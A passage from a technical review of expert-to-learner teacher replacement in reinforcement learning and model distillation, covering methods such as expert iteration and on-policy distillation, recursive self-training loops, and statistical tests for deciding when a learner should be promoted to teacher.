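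Affinita and colleagues tested the method on 34 simulated tasks, 25 in continuous control and 9 in grid worlds, with 20 million training steps and five repetitions per task. On average, the experts reached about 60% of the best final score in the control tasks and about 70% of the maximum in the grid worlds. The table gives the median number of steps to reach 75% of the best final score on a task, and the average final score as a share of the best method's.

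| Method | Steps (millions) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive guidance | 5.1 | 0.958 |
| Expert plays a shrinking first part of each run | 5.8 | 0.889 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Expert's share falls to zero over 2.5 million steps | 6.6 | 0.849 |
| Expert's share falls to zero over 5 million steps | 8.7 | 0.860 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 11.9 | 0.665 |

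Cloning followed by reinforcement learning was faster in the grid worlds (4.3 million steps against 7.8 million), but its average final score was lower (0.649 against 0.960).

A better expert also kept its share for longer. In one task, the expert was a planner whose internal model had either correct or incorrect masses for the moving parts. λ reached zero after 9.8 million steps when the masses were correct and after 2.2 million when they were 90% too low. Even with the worse planner, the learner finished ahead of one trained without an expert.

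Even an expert that always fails can be useful. On a simulated frozen lake full of holes, the expert planned the shortest path without accounting for the slippery ice and never reached the goal. A learner without an expert never left the start. With adaptive guidance, the learner kept to the expert's general route but learned to avoid the holes, and it reached the goal in 98.5% of attempts, compared with 28% for the best rival method.

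The method's weakness is that it uses one value of λ for the whole task. If the expert is better only in rare states, as in the delivery example, the learner does better on average and λ falls to zero. The learner must then discover by trial and error what the expert could have shown it. Choosing between expert and learner in each state avoids this, but only if the value estimates are right.

### Following the teacher only where it helps

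Language models let expert and learner divide the role more finely, token by token. *When to Follow the Teacher* first tested how often a teacher's advice helps. The researchers took 512 answers by a 1.7-billion-parameter pupil and found the token in each where the pupil disagreed most with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. They replaced that token with the teacher's top-ranked one and let the pupil finish the answer. This turned 9.6% of the answers from wrong to right and 9.8% from right to wrong, although the teacher was the stronger model.

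Advantage-based on-policy distillation multiplies the teacher's probability of each action by that action's advantage when the pupil finishes alone. Suppose the pupil chooses between two tokens at random, then succeeds 60% of the time after the good one and 40% after the bad one. The advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. Plain distillation from a teacher that chooses the bad token 70% of the time would lower the pupil's success rate from 50% to 46%. With advantage weights, the good token gets 0.3 × 0.1 = +0.03 and the bad one gets 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.07, so the pupil moves towards the good token despite the teacher's preference.

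The researchers avoid generating extra answers by estimating the whole training target from answers the pupil has already written and whether they were correct. If an answer does better than the pupil's other attempts at the same problem, training reinforces its tokens, most strongly those the teacher also rates highly, and discourages the teacher's alternatives. If the answer does worse, these effects reverse.

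The researchers prove that a small enough exact update of this kind can't lower the pupil's average reward. The teacher doesn't have to be better than the pupil, and the proof holds even when the two are identical, because the reward supplies the new information. An expert that the pupil has overtaken can therefore keep teaching, though it may waste updates on the wrong tokens.

In mathematics, the pupil scored 35.0% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 32.6% for the better form of plain distillation. It also led by 78.4% to 73.2% on held-out problems similar to those used in training, but was slightly behind on a third set, at 15.8% to 16.0%. All these teachers were stronger than the pupil or had seen the solution, so only the proof supports using a teacher that the pupil has overtaken.

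### Copying the improvement instead of the behaviour

A weaker model may also have improved in a way that a stronger one can use. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, compare a small teacher with its own earlier version, from before reinforcement learning. Their method, Direct-OPD, gives each token the signal

log p_teacher(x_t) − log p_earlier(x_t)

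ExOPD adds this difference to ordinary distillation. Direct-OPD also uses the difference, but keeps the pupil close to its own starting point instead of pulling it towards the teacher. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability for a token from 20% to 40%, and a stronger pupil already gives it 60%. Plain distillation pulls the pupil down to 40%. Direct-OPD's target is 80% if there is one alternative token and the difference and the pupil's starting point are weighted equally.

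In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter pupil started at 56.7% on AIME 2024, ahead of its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, JustRL, at 51.3%. Plain distillation lowered the pupil's score to about 50%, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%. A 4-billion-parameter pupil from another model family, which started even further ahead of the teacher, improved from 72.5% to 77.6% with Direct-OPD.

The signal is only reliable on text the small models can handle. In one comparison, training on answers of up to 2,000 tokens gave 48.8%, while training on up to 6,000 gave 45.6%. Feng and colleagues suspect the result was lower because the later parts of the pupil's answers were too unfamiliar to the small models. They also found that the right strength for the pull towards the starting point differs from pair to pair.

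Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use the same difference more cautiously. The pupil trains by reinforcement learning on checked answers, which gives an update direction g for each token. Let d be the direction in which the teacher's preferences changed, scaled to length one. The new update is

g + λ · (d · g) · d

so the part of g that lies along d grows by half at their usual setting of λ = 0.5, and the rest stays the same. (This λ is unrelated to the expert's share above.) If g is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the update becomes (4.5, 4). If g is (−3, 4), it becomes (−4.5, 4). The pupil thus moves away from the teacher faster when the reward favours doing so. If all its attempts at a problem fail, g is zero and the teacher has no effect at all.

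An 8-billion-parameter pupil started at 26.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, behind its 4-billion-parameter teacher's 38.7%. It overtook the teacher during training and averaged 51.9% over five checkpoints, while plain distillation and reinforcement learning alone each averaged about 39.4%. In a logic puzzle, a teacher that solved only 29% of the problems helped its pupil reach about 88%. The teacher's influence faded as training continued because the pupil's own updates had less and less in common with the teacher's direction.

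Park and colleagues also tested Direct-OPD, and it did worse than reinforcement learning alone, averaging 37.8% against 45.4% on three tasks. This doesn't refute Feng and colleagues, because their clearest successes involved pupils that were already ahead of the teacher, while Park and colleagues' pupils started far behind. Park and colleagues also used the published settings, and the method is known to be sensitive to its settings. Still, their result is a good reason to check results against an outside signal when relying on a weak teacher's direction.

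### Learning in both directions

So far the expert has stayed fixed. If it can be trained, it can also learn from the learner, much as search programs and neural networks improve each other in games. In *Dual Policy Distillation*, Lai, Zha and colleagues (2020) tried a symmetrical exchange between two policies that start from different random weights and practise the same task separately. Each improves by reinforcement learning, then copies the other, mainly in states where the other has the higher estimated value.

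At first they copied only in those states. Errors in the value estimates caused many states to be misclassified and led to poor results, so they replaced the rule with a gradual weight, exp(α · difference in value). With α = 1, a state where the other policy's value is 0.5 higher gets a weight of 1.65, and one where it is 0.5 lower still gets 0.61.

Lai and colleagues gave each policy half as much practice as a single policy training alone. On four simulated movement tasks, the average score with one standard algorithm rose by only 2% to 4%, and the differences were mostly smaller than the variation between runs. The best scores improved more. The exchange also made the two policies more alike, which leaves them less to teach each other. The average distance between their actions fell from 0.43 to about 0.3 during training, while two policies that trained independently stayed more than 2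 apart.

Human experts can learn from a program too. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that had surpassed all human players. They kept only concepts that another network could learn from example positions. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions. All four did better the second time, though with so few players some of the gain may have come from practice. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, so the grandmasters were not learning from a program that had imitated them.

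## What happens when the swap is repeated?

A learner that replaces its expert as the teacher could later be replaced by its own pupil, and so on for many generations. If every pupil copies its teacher exactly, every generation has the same policy and earns the same score. Inexact copying changes the policy, but it doesn't select for changes that raise the score. Lasting gains therefore need a step that improves the policy between one copy and the next.

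Each round gains what the improvement step adds, minus what the pupil loses in copying the teacher. If the teacher scores 5 points more than the policy it came from and the pupil scores 2 points less than the teacher, the round gains 3 points. Repeating the swap stops raising the score once the improvement is no larger than the copying loss.

The improvement can come from search (looking ahead before acting), an outside reward, filtering out poor attempts, or information that only the teacher has. Some of these sources keep producing improvement for much longer than others.

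### A search that its pupil makes stronger

Search in board games has lasted longest as the expert under repeated swaps. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with stones. The expert was a Monte Carlo tree search, which needs only the rules of the game. It simulates 10,000 continuations from the current position, returning more and more often to moves that have led to wins, and then plays the move it tried most.

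Two versions of a network were first trained to imitate this search. One learned only which move the search chose, and the other learned what share of the simulations went to each move. Both mispredicted the chosen move about 47% of the time, but the second version played better, by about 50 points on the Elo rating scale. Its training penalized it less for confusing two nearly equal moves than for missing an important one. After three rounds of DAgger, the second version won 87 of 162 games against the search it had been trained to imitate.

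The learner had caught up with its expert and could have replaced it, but a new network that copied it would have gained nothing. Anthony and colleagues instead put the network inside the search. When the program decides which move to simulate next, it now adds a bonus to each move's usual score:

100 · π(a|s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

Here π(a|s) is the network's probability for move a, and n(s, a) is the number of times the search has already tried it. If the network gives a move a 40% probability, the bonus is 40 before the first try, 0.4 after 99 tries and 0.04 after 999. A move's win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the bonus outweighs it at first and the network determines which moves the search tries. The simulated results matter more later.

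The network only matched the plain search that had taught it, but a search guided by the network beat the plain one in 97% of games. Consulting the network halved the search's speed. This mattered little, since doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original.

Expert iteration repeats this exchange:

1. The current network plays games against itself, and the program saves one position from each game.
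2. The search, guided by that network, analyses each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new network trains to predict those shares.
4. The new network takes the old one's place inside the search, which produces better labels in the next round.

Anthony and colleagues note that without step 4, the version that keeps all its earlier data is DAgger. The search remains the teacher throughout, but each learner improves every label that the next one receives.

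Later networks, playing without search, comfortably beat guided searches from earlier in training. The final guided search won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. The program was still improving when training ended, so the experiment does not show where the gains would have stopped.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently, applied the same loop to Go with roughly 100,000 times as much training computation. It evaluated positions with a network instead of playing simulated games to the end. Each new version had to defeat the current one before replacing it. However, in some games strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*).

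Its successor, AlphaZero, reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi (*Policy Gradient Search*, 2019). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in chess it searched 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish. AlphaZero could examine far fewer positions because its network had learned from earlier searches which moves were worth examining. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) compares learning to fast, intuitive human thinking and planning to slow, exact reasoning.

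Search can keep improving the teacher in a game because the rules provide an outside signal, determining exactly what each move leads to and who has won at the end. Most tasks outside games have no simulator that provides this signal.

### The gain from one round

Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*, extended the idea to tasks where the program must learn how the world responds to its actions. They describe a fast policy, which acts once training is over, and a slow policy, which plans ahead and exists only during training. In each round, the program plans an improvement close to the current fast policy, and the fast policy then imitates the plan. They prove that the fast policy's score rises by at least

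Δ + a / (1 − γ) − βε / (1 − γ)²

The terms have the following meanings:

- Δ is the slow policy's lead over the current fast policy.
- a is the average advantage of the new fast policy's actions, measured against the slow policy. It is zero for a perfect copy.
- γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the task's length.
- β limits how far the fast policy may move in one round, and ε is the largest average advantage or disadvantage in any single state.

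With Δ = 5, a = 0.1, γ = 0.9, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the guaranteed gain is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 points. Sun and colleagues assume that imitation succeeds, so that a is at least zero. This assumption is hard to satisfy when β is small, because a policy that can change only slightly can't copy a much better planner. In that case a is negative and cancels most of Δ.

The guaranteed gain shrinks when the planner finds little to improve near the current policy. A small gain means that both policies are close to the best possible only under extra conditions, including that training starts from states like those an ideal policy would visit. Otherwise, the loop may be stuck at policies that could still be improved.

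The planner's model of the world needs to be accurate only in the states the current fast policy visits. Errors there reduce the planner's lead over that policy.

### Labels from a teacher that was still improving

A pupil that keeps its old training data also keeps labels from earlier, worse teachers. Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, asked how much harm these labels do. One of their examples of an improving teacher is a person still getting used to a robot's controls.

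They measure the pupil's regret, which is its total error over N rounds minus the total error of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. The error is the squared distance between the pupil's action and the teacher's label. They prove that

R_final ≤ R_received + 4δ · (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N)

R_received is the regret computed with the labels the pupil received, and R_final is the regret computed with the labels the last teacher would have given. D_i is the average distance between the two teachers' actions in the states of round i, and δ is the largest possible distance between two actions.

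Suppose the teacher stabilizes so that D_i = 1/i. After 100 rounds the distances add up to 5.2, an average of 0.052 per round, and after 10,000 rounds they add up to 9.8, an average of about 0.001. The early labels therefore matter less and less. If the teacher kept changing and D_i stayed at 0.1, the average would also stay at 0.1.

In this scheme, a promotion is a single change of teacher. If the expert labels the first five rounds and the learner labels all the rest, D_i is zero from the sixth round on, and the expert's labels add only a fixed amount to the total. The pupil can therefore keep those labels and still approach its new teacher's behaviour.

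The guarantee covers only the pupil's agreement with the last teacher. It holds even if the teachers settle on a bad policy, and Balakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that they separately assume the labels improve. If the pupil's network is too simple, even the best policy in hindsight may be a poor copy of the last teacher.

The teacher in these experiments was a planner that learned a model of the world from the pupil's runs. The pupil nearly matched the planner on two simulated robot tasks and tracked its performance on a real surgical robot, though it took longer to catch up when the task involved both arms. Its gains therefore levelled off near the planner's score, as expected from imitation.

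### Copying with nothing new

A network can also train on the predictions of another network with the same architecture. The resulting networks, called born-again networks, often predict new examples better than the networks they copied, which is surprising because this training uses no search, reward or new data.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain how this can happen when each network fits a curve to the previous network's output. Each curve is a sum of simple shapes called basis functions, and a penalty during fitting favours simpler curves. Every round applies the penalty again, so the curve uses fewer and fewer basis functions. To simplify, suppose each round keeps 90% of the broad outline and 50% of the fine detail. After four rounds, about 66% of the outline and 6% of the detail remain.

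Much of the detail lost in the first few rounds may be noise that the original network memorized, so these rounds can improve accuracy. Further rounds remove detail that the task requires, and accuracy falls.

This theory covers curve fitting, where an output doesn't affect the next input, so it doesn't apply directly to policies. Still, in Wu and colleagues' experiment with fresh copies of a language model, the second round also undid the first round's gain.

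### What a model can gain from its own judgement

A model can also judge its own answers and train on those it approves of. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this could help with the generation-verification gap:

gap = (accuracy of the approved answers) − (accuracy of all answers)

In their example, a model answers a word problem five times and gets it right three times, an accuracy of 60%. It approves three of the answers, two of which are right, so the approved answers are 66.7% accurate, a gap of 6.7 points over the model's original accuracy. If training on the approved answers loses 2 points in copying, the next model gains at least 4.7 points. A perfect judge would have approved only right answers, and the gap would have been 40 points.

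The gap was zero or negative for the smallest models under nearly every way of asking for a judgement, even though these models solved some problems. With some ways of asking, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining computation.

The effect of judging also depends on which model judges which. On school mathematics problems, a 72-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 24.9 points by picking out the better ones. It raised the accuracy of its own answers by 2.4 points. When the small model judged the large model's answers, their accuracy fell by 4.1 points. This suggests that an expert would judge a learner's work poorly once the learner far outperforms it, but that the learner could still judge weaker pupils well.

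When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle, the gap shrank to about zero within a few rounds, regardless of model size. A likely reason is that once a model has trained on the answers it rated highly, most of its remaining mistakes are ones it can't detect. The answers also became less varied.

### A new teacher for every batch

Checking answers against known solutions removes this limit. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, build a new teacher from each batch of checked answers:

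1. The current model writes 16 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, and a program marks them right or wrong.
2. A copy of the model trains on this one batch for dozens of updates, far more than usual. It learns more from the marks but also changes in ways that don't help.
3. The copy becomes the teacher. The current model trains on the same answers for only about 10 updates, which reinforce the tokens that the teacher has made more likely and discourage those it has made less likely.
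4. The updated model begins the next batch, and a copy of it becomes the next teacher.

The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy, in per cent, on three competitions. Chen and colleagues also used one of the three to choose their settings, which may inflate the scores somewhat.

| Batch | Teacher | Pupil | Pupil's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 67.9 | – |
| 1 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 3.2 |
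| 2 | 75.6 | 73.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 77.2 | 76.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 0.7 |

The pupil was a better model to continue from than its trained copy, even though the copy outscored it in each of the first three batches. When Chen and colleagues continued from the copy, another batch raised its score only from 73.8% to 74.0%. A less heavily trained copy fell from 70.6% to 68.4%. The pupil went from 71.1% to 76.4% two batches later.

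In batch 4, the new teacher was only 0.3 points better than the previous one, and further distillation with the usual method no longer helped. Chen and colleagues then changed the signal by comparing the new teacher with the much weaker pupil from batch 1, which pushed the current pupil further away from its old behaviour.

In batches 5 and 6, Chen and colleagues used a damaged teacher, and the teachers listed in the table for those batches are only for comparison. They trained the damaged model with no limit on how far it could change, so it first lost much of its skill and then recovered part of it. In a separate test, a model trained this way averaged 36.4%, far below the original model's 68.5%. Yet the difference between the recovered model and its low point was informative enough to raise a pupil to 71.1%.

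Even so, the gains in the last two batches were below 1 point. In runs that used damaged teachers from the start, a 9-billion-parameter model gained 2.7, 3.6 and 0.3 points in three batches, and a 27-billion-parameter model gained 2.2, 0.8 and 1.4.

### Extrapolating again and again

Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, build a new teacher after every reinforcement learning step. The step uses checked answers to turn an old version of the model into a new one, and the program then extends the change:

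log p_teacher = log p_old + β · (log p_new − log p_old) + constant

The new version trains towards this teacher using the same answers, and the result starts the next round. The factor β falls from 1.2 to 1 during training. ExOPD extrapolates in the same way but with a fixed teacher. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, describes RISE as a system that uses its own training history to produce supervision.

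On six mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.7% with the better of two versions of RISE and 60.0% with reinforcement learning alone. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 50.2% and 45.4%. A second pass of reinforcement learning over the same answers reached only 60.5% and 47.3%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the difference.

Li, Yavuz and Joty also removed each half of the loop in turn. Without the reward, the model extrapolated only from its own previous changes. Within 60 steps, its accuracy on one benchmark fell to 2.4% and its answers ran on until they hit the length limit. Without distillation, the extrapolated teacher became the next model directly, and the two models averaged 60.3% and 45.6%, almost the same as with reinforcement learning alone. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the pupil had to learn from the teacher gradually.

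The useful amount of extrapolation shrinks as training continues. A separate test extended the total change since the start of reinforcement learning. After 50 steps, doubling that change raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition by 7.3 points, but after 100 steps it lowered accuracy by 15 points. By step 200, even a factor of 1.5 lowered it by 7.7 points. This is why β has to fall. At β = 1, the teacher is identical to the new version, so there is nothing more to learn from it. In programming, RISE learned faster than reinforcement learning alone but finished at a similar level.

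*Beyond the Last Loop* (Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically why repeated extrapolation can run out of control. The paper studies looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times and can make a prediction after every pass. Let f be the last pass's log probabilities minus the first pass's. Adding w · f to the last pass's log probabilities gives a teacher that favours tokens that became more likely between the first pass and the last.

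Now suppose the program rebuilds this teacher from the current model at every step and the pupil catches up each time. If the first pass stays the same, the difference grows as follows:

1. At the start, the difference is f.
2. The first teacher adds w · f, so the difference becomes (1 + w) · f once the pupil has caught up.
3. The second teacher enlarges the new difference by the same factor, to (1 + w)² · f.
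4. After k rounds, the difference is (1 + w)^k · f.

With w = 0.5, the difference is 7.6 times as large after five rounds. If the first pass gives two tokens equal probability and the last pass prefers one of them by 60% to 40%, that preference reaches 80% after three rounds and 96% after five. The preference grows without any new evidence about which token is right, and the process has no stable end point.

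A teacher that never changes has the opposite problem: the pupil soon learns what it can from the teacher, which then keeps it from improving further. Zhang freezes the teacher until the pupil has nearly matched it, then rebuilds it. The pupil also trains on a reward for correct answers throughout. With this method, a 1.4-billion-parameter model improved from 61.15% to 64.20% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.32% for reinforcement learning alone. The results come from a single run of 100 steps, which is too short to show where the gains would level off.

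The effect of the reward can also compound from round to round. Zhang considers a simplified case with no extrapolation. Each round ends at the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the teacher, and the resulting pupil becomes the next teacher. Every round then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. If that factor is 3, a model that starts out answering correctly 10% of the time reaches 25%, then 50%, then 75%. The odds grow geometrically here too, but in favour of answers that have passed a check. As with filtering, this works only if the model sometimes finds a correct answer.

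## How can a promotion be tested?

A promotion test must establish whether the learner outscores the expert and whether it would teach the pupil better. We can compare their scores by running both policies and counting successes, but comparing them as teachers requires training some pupils. Scores can't replace this second comparison, because the higher-scoring learner in the delivery example produced the worse pupil.

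### How many runs a comparison needs

Each test run ends in success or failure, so a measured success rate depends partly on luck. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a policy that succeeds with probability p in each of n runs. For a policy with an 80% chance of success, the standard error over 100 runs is 4 percentage points.

Suppose the expert succeeds with probability p_E and the learner with probability p_L. To tell them apart, a developer needs about

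n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p_E(1 − p_E) + p_L(1 − p_L)] / (p_L − p_E)²

runs of each policy. The 1.96 limits the chance of "finding" a difference between two equally good policies to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. Telling 85% from 80% takes 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 runs per policy. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 200.

Few robotics teams can run that many trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 per setting, because somebody has to reset the scene after each trial and large policies run slowly. With 50 trials each, a policy with a true success rate of 80% will outscore one with a true rate of 85% in about one comparison out of five.

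### The best of ten checkpoints

Developers usually test several checkpoints saved during training and keep the one that did best, which makes that checkpoint look better than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80%, and each gets 100 test runs. The highest measured success rate will be about 86% on average, because the largest of ten chance errors averages about 1.5 standard errors.

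Choosing the best of several checkpoints by their test scores can easily produce a false promotion. Suppose the expert is known to succeed 80% of the time, and ten checkpoints that are only as good as the expert are each tested on 100 runs. If the rule is to promote any checkpoint that reaches 85%, at least one will pass about three times in four. Even with 1,000 runs per checkpoint, the best score will overstate that checkpoint's true success rate by about 2 points on average. Testing the winner again on new runs, and judging it only on those, removes this bias.

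In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision*, Zhang (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on ten household tasks and tested five checkpoints on 100 scenes. The last four scored between 73% and 77%, and Zhang continued with the one at 77%. Some of its lead is probably luck, because Zhang used the same scenes to choose the checkpoint and to report its score. Zhang set aside another 100 scenes for a final test but has not used them yet.

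### Testing both policies on the same scenes

Comparing the two policies takes fewer runs if both start from the same scenes, because an easy or difficult scene then affects both. Only scenes where one policy succeeds and the other fails provide evidence of which is better.

Zhang compared two policies this way. Both started from the 77% checkpoint and trained for another 2,000 updates. The policy trained on the original demonstrations alone scored 78%, while the one trained on a mixture of those demonstrations and a teacher's corrections scored 88%. The table shows how many scenes had each outcome.

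| | Succeeded with corrections | Failed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without corrections | 70 | 8 |
| Failed without corrections | 18 | 4 |

If the policies were equally good, each of the 26 disagreements would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 happens in 7.55% of such series, so this 10-point lead misses the usual 5% standard. (Half of the gain also came from a single task, putting cream cheese in a bowl.)

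Pairing reduces the number of runs more when the policies disagree less often. If they disagree in a share D of the scenes and their success rates differ by d, the test needs about 7.84 · (D − d²) / d² scenes. For example, if the learner succeeds in 85% of scenes and the expert in 80%, and they disagree in 10%, about 300 scenes are enough, instead of 900 separate runs of each policy. Pairing helped much less in Zhang's test because the policies agreed on 74 of the 100 scenes, only slightly more than the roughly 71 expected from two unrelated policies with the same scores.

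### Stopping early without cheating

Running 50 trials, then 50 more if the result is unclear, raises the risk of a false finding with an ordinary test, because each look at the data is another chance for a lucky result to pass. A developer who looks ten times at two equally good policies, and stops at the first result that passes the 5% test, will declare a winner about 19% of the time. Snyder and colleagues call this practice inadvertent p-hacking.

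Their method, STEP, is a sequential test, meaning one that allows the results to be checked repeatedly as they come in. The developer fixes the permitted error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the program counts how often each policy has succeeded so far. Depending on the two counts, the test ends in favour of the learner, ends in favour of the expert, or continues with another pair.

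The program sets the borders between these regions to keep the chance of ever stopping with a false claim within the limit, whatever success rate two equal policies share. The test ends quickly when the difference is large, but a small difference may use up all the trials without a decision, in which case the expert would stay on as teacher. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, and its advantage was largest in the hardest comparisons.

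Scoring only success or failure is crude, because a robot that drops the parcel on the doorstep gets the same zero as one that never moved. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to finer measures, such as partial progress. In its simulations, the average comparison ended well before the limit of 1,000 trials. However, measuring progress is slightly different from measuring success, because a learner could make more progress on average and still finish the task less often.

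With several candidates, the risk of error also grows with the number of comparisons. An expert and ten learners form 55 pairs. To keep the risk of any mistake at 5%, the simplest correction allows each pair only a 0.09% risk, which takes many more trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reuses this allowance. If two comparisons start with 2.5% each and the first is decided, its share passes to the second, which can then use the full 5%. The program also directs new trials to policies whose comparisons are still undecided, and a developer can stop at any time with a partial ranking.

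AnyRank can use simulator results to choose which comparisons to settle first. If the simulator is wrong, the test may take longer, but the limit on errors still holds. AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer trials on real robots than other methods that control the error rate. A promotion requires even less testing than a full ranking, since ten comparisons with the expert are enough and the order of the losers doesn't matter.

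### Promotion matches in game programs

Game programs have the longest record of formal promotion tests. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best network found so far. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the current best, with both using 1,600 search simulations per move. If the newest network won more than 55% of the games, it took over generating the training games.

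KataGo, a later Go program, used a more lenient rule that required a candidate to win at least 100 of 200 games (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The table shows how often a candidate passes each test, depending on the share of games it would win in the long run. The ranges for AlphaGo Zero depend on whether exactly 220 wins count as a pass.

| Candidate's true win rate | Passes AlphaGo Zero's test | Passes KataGo's test |
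|---|---|---|
| 45% | under 0.01% | 9% |
| 50% | 2–3% | 53% |
| 52% | 10–13% | 74% |
| 55% | 48–52% | 93% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99% |

AlphaGo Zero's test almost never accepted a weaker network, but it also rejected most small improvements. Training continued after a rejection, so a later checkpoint could pass once enough small gains had added up. Until then, an older network generated the training games. KataGo's test accepted most small improvements. It also accepted about half of the candidates that were no better, which did little harm because an equal network produces equally good games. The main drawback was that it would also accept 9% of candidates with a true win rate of 45%.

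Wu reduced the noise in these matches by turning off the random moves used to vary the training games. The matches used 2 of at most 28 graphics processors.

AlphaZero dropped the test. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it kept a single network, updated it continually and always generated games with the latest version. This removed the need to play evaluation games and wait for a new network to pass, but a temporarily weaker network could then produce the training data.

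AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. That doesn't prove the test was useless, because AlphaZero differed in several other ways, and an equally strong player would win at least 60 of 100 games about 3% of the time.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) tried both approaches in *SAI*, a smaller project that trained a program to play Go on a 9×9 board. In the first run, they promoted each new network automatically after 2,000 games, and learning was fast and stable. In the second, they saved ten networks per generation, matched each against the previous network and promoted the best performer. They could not tell whether this improved learning, but it seemed to reduce the swings in playing strength.

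Skipping the test is less risky in games, because the search improves on the network's own choices before they become labels, and the rules determine who won. A learner that replaces a human expert in pure imitation has neither safeguard, so its errors go straight into the labels.

How carefully people decide when to stop a match also depends on how much error they can tolerate. West, Maire and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, ended a promotion match as soon as a 95% confidence interval for the challenger's win rate lay entirely above or below one half. If the interval became narrower than 10 points before that happened, which takes roughly 400 games, they ended the match without a promotion. They acknowledge that the confidence isn't exactly 95% because of the repeated looks described above, but they considered the method precise enough for choosing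 which network generates training games.

Promotion matches are a poor measure of total progress. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained another 9×9 Go program, in which a new network had to win 55% of 400 games to be promoted. Adding up the gains from the promotion matches alone gave the last network an Elo rating of 4720, but a rough calibration against networks from the SAI project put it at about 2950.

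Pasqualini and colleagues say that ratings from such matches are bound to be too high. A network is promoted only if it wins at least 55% of its games, and that result counts as a gain of at least 35 Elo points even if it was mostly luck. Over 56 promotions, the excess came to 1,770 points, or about 32 per promotion. Their program passed every test along the way but lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. A series of promotions therefore needs an occasional match against a fixed outside opponent.

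### A pilot test of teaching

All these matches measure how well a candidate plays. To find out how well it teaches, a developer can run a small version of the planned training with both teachers:

1. Make several identical copies of the pupil, or of a smaller model like it.
2. Let the expert teach half of them and the learner the other half, with the same method, number of labels and number of updates. The pupils should act for themselves during training, so that both teachers have to label the pupils' mistakes.
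3. Have all the pupils perform the same new tasks without help.
4. Promote the learner only if its pupils score higher by more than chance would explain.

Zhang's comparison is a good model because its two policies had the same starting point and the same number of updates. In a second experiment, in which a robot moved cans, the starting policy succeeded in 91 of 130 scenes. Further training on the original data raised this to 102, and training with the teacher's corrections raised it to 112. Without the policy trained further on the original data, all 21 additional successes would have been attributed to the corrections, which account for about 10. In a promotion test, one group would receive the expert's corrections and the other the learner's.

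Zhang trained only one policy of each kind, which is too few for a firm conclusion. Pupils of the same teacher score differently from run to run, as they did in Ma's programming experiment, and adding test tasks doesn't reduce this variation. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the difference between the averages of two groups of three pupils has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a lead of 5 points is only just convincing.

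The pilot also shows which states the pupils reach, so the developer can test the teachers there directly. For example, the developer can pick some of these states at random, let each teacher take over, and count how often it completes the task. In the delivery example, 20 takeovers off the route would be enough to expose the learner's weakness, since the expert would succeed about 15 times and the learner about 2.

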